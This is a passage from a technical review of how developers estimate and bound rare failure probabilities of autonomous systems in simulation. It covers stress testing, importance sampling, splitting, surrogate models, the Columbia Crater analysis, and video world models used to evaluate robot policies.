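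The NRC now wants the frequency of an event to determine which of the two methods applies. The agency announced a proposed rule in July 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes the thresholds in the draft guidance. Operators would use the traditional conservative methods for events with a frequency of at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. For events between that frequency and once in a million reactor-years, they would use realistic methods and evaluate the key uncertainties. Rarer events would need no analysis unless another regulation required it. Operators would classify each event by the upper 95% confidence bound on its frequency, so poor data would make stricter treatment more likely.

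This scheme needs a frequency for every event, including events in types of reactor that have hardly ever operated. The committee, which advises the NRC, considers the approach viable but has doubts about applying it to new designs. The existing requirements for unlikely accidents grew out of experience with conventional reactors and may not be sufficient for a plant with a novel coolant and passive safety systems. The committee suggests that such plants may need a separate assessment of defence in depth, meaning independent layers of protection, so that if one fails the others still work.

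## Finding and counting rare failures inside a simulator

Even if the simulator matches the world perfectly, a certificate can be wrong if the developer has missed or miscounted the rare failures inside it. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. The last two require a probability model of the disturbances.

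Only an estimate of the total failure probability can support a claim that failures are rare. Suppose one controller fails in a single sequence of events, with a probability of one in a million, and another fails in 500 different sequences, each with that same probability. A search for the most likely failure finds a one-in-a-million sequence for both, although the second controller fails 500 times as often. The search shows that the failure probability is at least one in a million, but a certificate needs an upper limit.

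### Searching for likely failures

Searches still help find faults to repair, and likely failures usually matter more than far-fetched ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that some failure is almost always possible, since an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment.

One method gives a second program control over the random events in the simulator, such as wind or the manoeuvres of other pilots. The program learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to cause likely failures. At each time step it chooses a disturbance, and the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, a negative number, is added to its score. The program receives a bonus if the run ends in failure, and otherwise a penalty equal to the run's smallest distance from failure. A disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 lowers the score by 6.9 points, whereas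 two disturbances of 1 in 100 lower it by 9.2. The program therefore learns to prefer the single disturbance, which is ten times as probable as the pair.

The internal state of a large simulator is often inaccessible, and setting every random quantity by hand would be laborious. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a way around both problems for aircraft simulations. The program chooses only the seeds of the random number generators, and the same seeds always reproduce the same run.

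Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X has since become an international standard. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of American radar data. The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search found a near collision, meaning a breach of the separation rule described earlier, in 18 encounters.

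Several of these near collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. In other cases a pilot turned unusually sharply, accelerated suddenly towards the other aircraft, or flew against the instruction before obeying it. Most near collisions had more than one cause. Lee and colleagues considered many of the manoeuvres very unlikely in practice. They thought the sudden ones were even rarer than in their model, because the simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier to prevent such cases, but it would then have given more unnecessary alerts.

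The program was steering the aircraft towards each other, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In almost six million random encounters from the same radar model, the probability of a near collision was 0.017% with another version of ACAS X and 0.022% with its predecessor, TCAS. The other 82 encounters don't count as safe either, because Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible in them or the search had missed it.

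Until recently, researchers had tested such methods almost entirely on simple driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied two of them to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scene, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. A textbook driving model crashed in 40% of plain random runs. The commercial planner did not crash in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours.

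After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in about 95% of 300 runs, at a computing cost of two cents per collision, but it tended to repeat one pattern of failure. The other method trains a diffusion model, the kind of generator used for images, on the most dangerous perception errors found so far. It caused collisions in only 3% of runs, at 52 cents each, but the collisions were more varied and the errors behind them were far more probable. Of its nine collisions, four were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

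These percentages are not the truck's failure probability either. The 2,000 clean runs limit that probability to 0.15% by the 3/n rule, but only for the assumed perception errors. Warner and colleagues chose the error distribution rather than measuring it on a real sensor. They meant it to be at least as bad as that of any acceptable sensor, with a typical error of 2 metres along the road at a distance of 50 metres. But the model assigns a probability to the error at each time step separately, whereas a real sensor that is 2 metres off may stay off for a whole second. A long run of similar errors is very improbable under the model, so a sensor could meet the 2-metre limit and still be more dangerous than the model assumes.

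### The cost of plain sampling

A developer who estimates a failure probability $p$ by counting failures in $n$ runs from the operational profile can expect a count of $np$, which typically varies by about $\sqrt{np}$ from one batch of runs to another. The relative error is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Estimating a failure probability $p$ to within a relative error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs, which would take more than three years on one processor at one second per run, or about 28 hours on a thousand processors. This is over 30 times the 3 million failure-free runs that the 3/n bound requires, because the estimate depends on observing failures. The number of runs grows in proportion to $1/p$, so a system that fails a tenth as often takes ten times as long to measure.

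### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects the estimated failure rate for this. In the earlier example, the needed gap is normally distributed with a mean of 25 metres and a standard deviation of 4, so a car that keeps 44 metres crashes about once in a million hard-braking events. Suppose for simplicity that the simulator draws the needed gap directly, although a real one would draw speeds, reaction times and road conditions and compute the gap from them.

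The developer first changes the distribution, for instance by moving its centre from 25 to 44 metres. Half of all runs now end in a crash. Each crash then receives a weight, which is its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the changed one. A crash that needed 44 metres has a weight of about 13 in a million, and one that needed 48 metres has a weight of about 0.1 in a million. Finally, the developer adds up the weights of all crashes and divides by the total number of runs, including the safe ones:

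$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the original density, $q(x)$ is the changed one, and the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as the changed distribution can produce every possible failure. In this example, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 540 runs, compared with 100 million under plain sampling.

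The ideal distribution would contain only failures, in their original proportions. Every run would then fail and have the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. But to construct this distribution, the developer would already need to know which situations fail and their total probability.

The cross-entropy method approaches the ideal distribution in steps. The developer chooses a family of distributions, such as normal curves with any centre, and draws a first batch of runs from the original distribution. The method keeps the most dangerous runs, typically 1% to 20% of the batch, and fits a new distribution to them, using weights to correct for how they were drawn. It then draws the next batch from the new distribution and repeats these steps until enough runs fail. In the example, keeping the worst tenth of each batch and holding the width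 fixed moves the centre from 25 metres to about 32, 38, 44 and finally 45. The developer then calculates the estimate from a last batch.

For small problems, a developer can compute the ideal distribution almost directly. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, did this for a car turning left while another approaches. They worked backwards from collisions to find the chance of a crash from every state. They then chose each disturbance at random, after multiplying the usual probability of each possible disturbance by the chance of a crash from the state it would lead to and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the crash chances are exact, this produces only failures, in proportion to how likely each one is. Each vehicle had 900 possible states, so two vehicles had 810,000 combinations. Five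 vehicles would have had about 590 trillion, so the researchers divided that scene into pairs of vehicles and trained a neural network to combine the solutions. In both scenes, the approach found more failures than the methods they compared it with.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Splitting, which structural engineers call subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. In the braking example, one event in ten needs a gap of more than 30.1 metres. Of those, one in ten needs more than 34.3 metres, and the next thresholds are 37.4, 39.9, 42.1 and 44 metres. Multiplying the six stages' probabilities of 0.1 gives $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

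The method starts with, say, 1,000 ordinary runs and keeps the 100 that came closest to failure. The mildest of these sets the first threshold. The method copies the 100 runs until there are 1,000 again, then changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes the run back below the threshold. The new set represents events beyond the first threshold, and its worst tenth sets the next one. Without the random changes, the later stages would contain only copies of a few early runs.

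If all runs within a stage were independent, 5,400 per stage would give a relative error of 10%, or 32,400 runs in total. The actual number is higher because copies of the same run resemble each other, and each round of random changes needs new simulations. But splitting doesn't require the developer to choose a family of distributions, and Corso and colleagues consider it better suited than the cross-entropy method to problems with many random inputs. Splitting does need a measure of how close a safe run came to failure. If a neural network brakes perfectly until it abruptly ignores some unusual vehicle, the size of the gap in ordinary runs doesn't indicate where that failure is.

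### Long simulations

Weights are harder to control in long simulations because every time step multiplies the weight by another ratio. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 steps produces a final weight of about 17,000, and a few such weights can dominate the estimate.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, let the changed distribution depend on what is happening in the simulation. A small neural network takes the current state as input and outputs the distribution for the next disturbance. For a pendulum that a controller holds upright, it learns to push left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right. They tested this on four systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs each, and measured how far the estimates were from the true failure probability:

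| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Error, plain sampling | Error, cross-entropy | Error, state-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Plain sampling performs about as badly as the formula predicts. With 50,000 runs, the pendulum should fall about once, which gives a relative error of around 100%. The "true" probabilities are estimates from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, that means about 200 falls and an uncertainty of 7%, so this comparison can't reliably measure the new method's 6% error.

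Most moments of a drive contain no danger and provide little information about crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) therefore removed the uncritical moments from the data used to train the simulated drivers around the car under test, and joined the critical ones together. The drivers learned when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, and weights corrected the results for how often they did so. Feng and colleagues also used these drivers on test tracks, where a real automated car responded to simulated traffic. They report that the method made the evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

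### Failures that the sampler never reaches

All these methods can miss a whole group of failures and still give a precise result. Suppose the controller in the braking example has a second fault. When the car ahead slows so gently that a gap of 7.3 metres would be enough, the controller mistakes it for a car at constant speed and never brakes. This happens in 5 of a million events, so the total failure probability is 6 in a million.

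The developer knows only about the hard-braking crashes and centres the changed distribution on 44 metres. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is about 1.02 in a million, with a standard error of 0.02 in a million. This is only a sixth of the true value, although the small standard error makes the result look excellent. The changed distribution would produce an event below 7.3 metres about once in 40 billion billion runs, so in practice no developer would ever see one. Such events would have an average weight of about 200 trillion, which is why the estimate is still right on average over infinitely many repetitions.

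Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this can happen for a normal distribution with failures in both tails. If the sampler targets one tail, the estimate settles on the probability of that tail alone, and the error computed from the runs very probably does not reveal that the other tail is missing. They also tested a two-dimensional problem with two groups of failures and a known answer. A cross-entropy method that used a single normal curve found one group and reported about half the true probability, usually with an apparent relative error below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method performed well with two curves, but the developer had to know that two were needed.

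Delecki and colleagues saw the same problem with their pendulum, which can fall to either side. The cross-entropy method pushed it only to one side, and its estimates were on average 54% too low. The estimates varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the procedure would have made the wrong answer look more reliable.

A common check is to look for very large weights, which Corso and colleagues treat as a sign of a poorly chosen distribution. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models, warns that weights can become extremely large when the changed distribution gives too little probability to some failures. The check works if the sampler occasionally reaches those failures, but in the braking example it never does, so no large weight appears.

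Developers can make such omissions less likely by starting searches from many different points, or by using older versions of the controller, which fail more often and may fail in related ways. They can also fit several distributions at once so that each can cover a different group of failures. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) does this with a mixture that adapts in stages, and gives accurate results in its examples for probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. But accuracy on test problems with known answers doesn't show that the method has found every group of failures in a new system.

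No choice of distribution can solve this for every system. If we divide all braking events into a million groups that are equally probable in real use, the changed distribution must give at least one group a probability of one in a million or less, because its probabilities also add up to 1. If all the failures are in that group, importance sampling needs at least as many runs to find one as plain sampling does. Any method that guarantees an upper limit with far fewer runs must therefore assume something about where failures can occur.

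### An upper limit from monotonicity

Arief and colleagues make such an assumption in their own method, Deep-PrAE, which aims for an upper limit on the failure probability instead of an exact estimate. They assume that if a situation leads to failure, every situation that is more extreme in all respects does too, which they call orthogonal monotonicity.

With this assumption, one safe run shows that many other situations are safe. Suppose the following car avoids a crash when the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and it reacts in half a second. It would then also avoid a crash whenever the car ahead brakes more gently and it reacts at least as fast. On a chart with braking on one axis and reaction time on the other, every point in the rectangle between a safe run and the origin is also safe. The method counts everything outside these rectangles as failure. This region contains all real failures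 and some safe situations, so its probability can't be lower than the true failure probability.

When many rectangles overlap, their outline has a lot of corners, which makes importance sampling inefficient. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to separate safe from failed runs, then adjust it until the region it labels safe lies entirely within the rectangles. This gives a smoother outline that is still conservative. A search then finds the most probable point in each part of the failure region, and the method centres a normal distribution on each point. In a car-following test, the smoother outline reduced the number of points from 5,644 to 42.

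That test simulated 60 seconds of driving, with 15 random accelerations by the car ahead. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) describes one simulated crash in which the car ahead slows repeatedly and the collision comes after 23 seconds. Arief and colleagues calculate that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million, while plain sampling would take 3.7 months.

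The guarantee requires random inputs that follow a normal distribution, though Arief and colleagues expect the method to extend to mixtures of normal distributions and to others without heavy tails. Monotonicity is the more demanding condition, and they say only that their car-following test comes close to meeting it. The simple braking formula used earlier plausibly meets it. The controller that ignores gentle slowing does not, because it can avoid a crash in an emergency stop and still crash in a mild one. Deep-PrAE would treat the mild event as safe because the emergency stop succeeded, so its upper limit could be too low.

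A developer can check for violations of monotonicity by looking for a failed run that is milder in every respect than a safe one. A single example disproves monotonicity, but finding none is weak evidence for it, especially for a neural network, because the developer checks only existing runs, which may come from the same sampler that missed a group of failures.

### Keeping some plain runs

Another safeguard, called a defensive mixture, needs no assumption about the shape of the failure region. The developer draws a share $\alpha$ of the runs from the changed distribution and the rest from the original operational profile. No weight can then exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With an even split, the largest possible weight is 2 instead of hundreds of trillions.

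Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit on the weights to derive an upper bound that holds for any finite number of runs $N$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the failure probability is at most

$$\bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W.$$

Here $\bar{Z}$ is the importance-sampling estimate and $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the weighted results. The second term shrinks when the changed distribution suits the known failures. The last term allows for failures the runs may have missed, even when the results look consistent.

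For the controller with two faults, the last term alone is about 0.17% with 10,000 runs, an even split and 95% confidence. The bound is correct, unlike the estimate of 1.02 in a million, but it is far too high to certify a failure rate near that estimate. Reducing the last term to one in a million would take about 17 million runs, while plain sampling needs only 3 million for a bound of one in a million if none of them fails.

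The method is more useful when failures are common enough to appear in the runs. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a following car whose supposedly safe starting positions came from a simplified model with braking of 8 m/s². When braking was 3 m/s², 0.845% of those positions led to a collision, nearly all of them close to the edge of the set. Their bound approached this value much faster than one from plain sampling. In a second test, a drone had to stay within a range of heights, and the true failure probability was about 1.37%. The gain was small there. After a million runs, the bound was 1.38% with the new method and 1.43% with plain sampling. The region the method had learned to target did not contain all the failures.

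*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, published by DNV, the certification company that employs one of the paper's authors, presents the method as a way to replace "we found no failures" with a quantified upper limit. It also states that this limit depends on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions. For failures as rare as one in a million, setting the limit takes millions of runs unless the developer can justify a stronger assumption.

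That is practical for the following car. The developer can use searches to find and repair faults, then run 3 million fresh plain trials of the final version in under an hour on a thousand processors. With the detailed model of tyres and brakes, each run takes an hour, so the same processors would need about four months for each new version of the controller.

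## Surrogate models in place of the full simulator

A developer can avoid the four-month wait by fitting a surrogate model to a few hundred runs of the detailed simulator, then querying the surrogate 3 million times in seconds. The resulting failure count is valid for the simulator only if the same conditions end in a crash in both models.

### Building a surrogate

The developer first chooses which operating conditions to simulate, usually spreading them evenly to avoid large gaps. Each run yields a margin. The developer then fits a function to these margins, draws conditions from the operational profile, and counts how often the function predicts a crash.

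The function may be a neural network, but engineers often prefer a Gaussian process when they have a few hundred runs. It starts with a large family of possible curves and assumes that similar conditions have similar margins. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades as conditions grow further apart. Each run rules out the curves that don't match its result. The average of the remaining curves is the prediction, and their spread, given as a standard deviation, is small near the runs and larger far from them.

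The spread in the surrogate's predictions helps decide where to run the simulator next, but it depends on the kernel. If the kernel is chosen for gradual change and the true margin drops sharply between two runs, the surrogate will predict the wrong margin there, with a small spread.

### A small average error and a wrong answer

In the original car-following example, both cars travel at 20 m/s, 30 metres apart. If only the follower's braking $b$ varies, the margin is $53.3 - 200/b$ metres, so the cars just touch when $b$ is 3.75 m/s². If $b$ is normally distributed with a mean of 6.5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s², the follower crashes in 2.3 of every million events.

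A developer who doesn't know this formula runs the simulator at 5, 6.5 and 8 m/s², a range that includes 99% of events, and fits a parabola through the three results. Averaged over the profile, the parabola is wrong by 9 centimetres, while the typical margin is over 20 metres. Most engineers would be delighted with it. But at 3.75 m/s², where the cars touch, it still predicts a margin of 3 metres. A much cruder surrogate, a straight line through two runs at 3.5 and 4 m/s², does far better where it counts:

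| Model | Average error, m | Braking at which the cars touch, m/s² | Crashes per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | | 3.75 | 2.3 |
| Parabola | 0.09 | 3.43 | 0.16 |
| Straight line | 17 | 3.77 | 2.6 |

The straight line is badly wrong for ordinary braking, where it predicts margins of nearly 40 metres. This does no harm because the failure count depends only on the sign of the margin, which the line gets right almost everywhere. The parabola understates the failure probability by a factor of 14. Three million queries of the parabola would most likely produce no crash, and the 3/n rule would then support a claim of less than one crash in a million, which is false for the simulator.

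*Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (2015) cites an earlier result that sampling a surrogate can give a wrong failure probability no matter how accurate the surrogate is. For example, if a system passes by a millimetre in a tenth of all conditions, a surrogate with an error of two millimetres could classify every one of those passes as a failure.

The remedy described there is a hybrid in which the developer trusts the surrogate in clear cases and reruns the real simulator whenever the predicted margin is close to zero. In the braking example, only about 16 of 3 million queries have a predicted margin below 4 metres. Rerunning them takes 16 hours of computing and finds all of the about seven crashes. With a cut-off of 2 metres, the hybrid would miss more than half of the crashes, because the parabola overestimates the margin by more than that.

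Later versions differ in how they allocate runs of the full simulator. *Estimating Failure Probability with Neural Operator Hybrid Approach* (2023) uses a neural network as the surrogate and more computation to cover a wider zone around the boundary. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) fixes the number of reruns and uses them on the samples where the Gaussian process's predictions are most uncertain. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) fits additional local surrogates near the boundary, where a single global one tends to be weak. None of these methods helps detect a crash where the surrogate predicts a wide margin with low uncertainty.

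### Bayesian Safety Validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that chooses simulator runs as it goes and needs only a pass or fail from each. A Gaussian process uses these results to predict the chance of failure for every condition. The boundary between passing and failing conditions lies where that chance is 50%.

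Each round adds three runs. One is where the surrogate is most uncertain, one is at the predicted boundary, and one is drawn at random from the region of predicted failures, in proportion to how often each condition occurs in use. The method at first weights the first two choices towards conditions that are common in use, then gradually removes this weighting so that it eventually explores the whole space.

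The failure probability then comes from the surrogate alone. For a system with two variables, Moss and colleagues lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the operating conditions and compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat{g}(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the operational likelihood of a grid point and $\hat{g}(x_i)$ is 1 if the surrogate predicts failure there and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling with an even spread of points as the changed distribution. It costs 250,000 queries and no further simulator runs. The grid is practical only for very few variables, since six variables at the same resolution would need about 16 million billion queries, and Moss and colleagues refer to other sampling methods for such cases.

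They tested the method on three toy problems with known answers, using 999 runs for each. For comparison, they fitted the same Gaussian process to 999 runs chosen without looking at earlier results. The outcome on the first problem is a good illustration of why average accuracy misleads:

| How the runs were chosen | Share of conditions classified correctly | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
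| Regular grid | 99.33% | 58% |
| Sobol sequence (evenly spread) | 99.12% | 51% |
| Latin hypercube (evenly spread) | 99.22% | 45% |
| Uniformly random | 99.19% | 26% |
| Bayesian Safety Validation | 99.98% | 0.7% |

Among the four simple designs, the regular grid classified the most conditions correctly but gave the least accurate estimate of the failure probability, because its few mistakes fell where the operational profile is dense. On the second problem, which has two separate square failure regions, the simple designs' estimates were off by 17% to 27% and the new method's by 0.7%. The new method had almost no advantage on the third problem, where the regular grid came within 0.3% and the new method within 0.1%.

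All three rules for choosing runs seem to matter. Using them together gave an average error of 3.6% with only 90 runs on the problem with two squares. Refining the boundary alone gave an error of 94%, because without exploration the search can stay in one failure region and miss the other. Importance samplers fail in the same way.

The practical test used a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an automated landing. The X-Plane flight simulator generated the images from two variables, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. A run counted as a failure if the network did not detect the runway. The method found 571 failures in 999 runs, where plain sampling would have found about six. It estimated the failure probability at 0.58%, and the estimate settled after about 400 runs.

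Nobody knows whether that figure is right, even for the simulator, because Moss and colleagues ran plain sampling only on the other test systems and so had no true value to compare it with. At a failure probability of 0.58%, about 17,000 plain runs would have been enough to check the estimate to within 10%, which seems a modest number for a system headed for certification. Moss and colleagues reported that the method was already supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They also stressed that the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approach angles and distances, which they had not learned from flight data.

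### Guarantees on surrogate error

Comparing a surrogate with a few extra simulator runs shows its error at those points. A guarantee for all other points needs an assumption.

One possible assumption is a limit on how fast the true margin can change. Suppose an engineer can prove that the margin changes by at most $L$ metres for each 1 m/s² change in braking, where $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. A run with a margin of $m$ metres then proves that every condition within $m/L$ of it is also safe. In the braking example, $L = 15$ is valid for all braking above 3.65 m/s². A run at 6.5 m/s² has a margin of 22.6 metres, which proves safety down to 5.0 m/s². Runs at 5.0, 4.11 and 3.80 m/s² extend the proof down to 3.753 m/s², and a fifth run at 8 m/s² covers strong braking. Together, the five runs show that at most 2.35 events per million end in a crash, compared with a true number of 2.29.

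The same constant limits the error of a surrogate. If the parabola matches the simulator at 5 m/s², the limits on their slopes guarantee an error below about 30 metres at 3.75 m/s². The actual error there is 3 metres, so the guarantee is correct but too loose to be useful that far from the nearest run.

The difficulty is knowing $L$. The steepest change between the developer's runs at 5, 6.5 and 8 m/s² is 6.2 metres per m/s², but the margin falls fastest below 5 m/s², where there are no runs. Using 6.2 as the constant would give a false proof that the car is safe down to 2.85 m/s², where it would need another 17 metres to stop in time. Engineers can derive a trustworthy constant from physics for tyres and brakes, but not for a neural network that brakes for one image and ignores a nearly identical one, since the margin may jump from 20 metres to a crash. The number of runs also multiplies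 with each added variable, and ten values for each of six variables already make a million combinations.

Conformal prediction bounds the surrogate's error without assuming anything about the shape of the function. The developer draws 99 fresh runs from the operational profile and records the surrogate's error in each. The next run from the same profile then has at least a 95% chance of an error no greater than the fifth largest of the 99. This is because the new error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five largest. The fresh runs and the later ones must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging profile meet this condition. It fails if runs are aimed at the boundary or if the profile changes, for example when the system is moved to a colder city.

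For the parabola, the method would typically give a limit of about 17 centimetres. That limit holds for 95% of events, but all the crashes are in the other 5%. A limit that fails for only one event in a million would need 999,999 fresh runs of the simulator, which would defeat the purpose of the surrogate. The developer can instead draw the fresh runs only from conditions near the predicted boundary and obtain a limit that holds there, but that limit would give no protection against a failure far from the boundary.

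### Crater and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a block of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had to judge from blurred film whether the impact had damaged its heat shield. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) describes how analysts at Boeing used a formula called Crater to predict how deep the foam had cut into the heat-resistant tiles:

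$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here $p$ is the depth, $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the length, diameter and density of the foam, $V$ is the part of its speed perpendicular to the tile, and $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the strength and density of the tile. Crater had the same role as a surrogate, although it was fitted to impact tests rather than simulator runs. Programs that compute an impact in detail existed, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because matching them to test results took so long.

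The test projectiles had a volume of at most 3 cubic inches and hit single tiles. Nobody had tested larger ones because nobody believed that debris that large could strike the shuttle. The analysts' larger estimate of the foam's volume was 640 times the tested maximum, and the board's best estimate was 400 times. The formula was valid for diameters up to 2 inches, but the analysts entered 6 inches. The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this analysis.

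Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, which meant that hot gas could reach the aluminium frame. The engineers concluded that the real damage would be milder, because Crater had overpredicted depth in tests and did not account for a dense lower layer that makes the tile stronger. But the tests had established this overprediction only for small projectiles. According to the board, the formula's precision outside its validated limits is unknown, so the engineers had no basis for correcting it in either direction.

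The fatal damage was to the wing's leading edge. A similar formula for the carbon panels there had been calibrated with ice projectiles in 1984. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of the 15 trajectories considered hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that the panel would hold. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. In findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the board concluded that the foam had critically damaged the leading edge and that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for assessing such impacts.

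Both formulas had predicted serious damage, so the surrogate alone was not to blame. The mistake was assuming that its known bias inside the tested range would also hold outside it. Someone could make the same mistake by checking a driving surrogate on dry roads, finding it slightly pessimistic, and assuming it will also be pessimistic on ice.

### Learned world models

Since about 2025, robotics researchers have built a new kind of surrogate, called a world model, from video generators. It is a neural network that takes the current camera images and a robot's next movement and generates the images that should follow. The robot's control program, called a policy, responds to the generated images as if they were real by choosing another movement, and the cycle repeats. Engineers don't have to program physical details such as the shape of a banana or the friction of a tablecloth. Some world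 models imitate a conventional simulator and others imitate the real world directly, so the evidence for them differs.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to serve as a surrogate model for a two-armed robot, and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. Eight versions of a policy attempted tasks such as putting grapes into a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The model ranked the eight versions accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would hurt performance most, followed by a new background and then toys added as distractions.

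The model also helped find hazards. In generated scenes, the policy closed a laptop with scissors lying on it and touched a human hand while reaching for a block. It did the same when Choromanski and colleagues recreated the scenes with real props. However, each episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated scenes.

Other comparisons with real robots show good agreement on relative performance. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduces a public ranking of eight policies, and the agreement improves with more trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six policies across 90 real sessions each and finds a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. In that study, the model received each policy's recorded movements, so the policies never had to react to generated images.

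*GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes such a correlation its main target. A high correlation is useful for choosing between policies but too weak for a certificate. If three policies have true success rates of 90%, 80% and 70% and a model predicts 99%, 89% and 79%, the correlation is perfect, yet the best policy's predicted failure rate is 1% instead of 10%. The real trials are also too few to check rare failures, since even 90 successes in 90 trials would only bound the failure probability at about 3%. The ranking may also not hold for new policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a new controller may reach states that the tested ones never visited, or exploit a flaw in the model.

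A surrogate's predicted success rates can be quite close to the full simulator's on average. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares a world model with a conventional simulator for eight policies that succeed in 29% to 85% of trials, and finds a mean difference of 2.8 percentage points. But for a policy that fails once in a thousand trials, an error of that size would be 28 times the failure probability. A second world model in the same test was less accurate for better policies, and underestimated the best one's success rate by 18.3 points.

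Surrogate models are again weak near the boundary between success and failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a small change, such as moving a basket slightly, sharply lowered a policy's success rate in a conventional simulator. In one set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses showed a smaller change than the simulator did. The models also gave inaccurate rates of failure from bad planning or clumsy execution, with average errors of 15.9 to 33.5 points. A developer who relied on them would tend to underestimate how easily a small change can make a policy fail.

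Generated videos sometimes show a robot succeeding at a task it failed, probably in part because the training data mostly shows robots succeeding. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robot that failed to lift a milk carton, while the generated video showed a clean lift. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports the same tendency for failed grasps. In that paper, additional training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a simulator.

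Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to repair existing models by training them on failures. They altered successful movements, for instance by loosening the grip, and executed the altered versions to see which ones failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a standard model had rated about 80% of verified failures as likely successes. After the training, this fell to 38% on average over four repaired models. With a real robot arm, a similar measure fell from 90% to 33%. However, one repaired model wrongly rejected 38% of successful movements, up from 31%, and on a set of longer tasks it was no better than chance at distinguishing failures from successes. A developer therefore can't assume that even a repaired model will err toward predicting failure.

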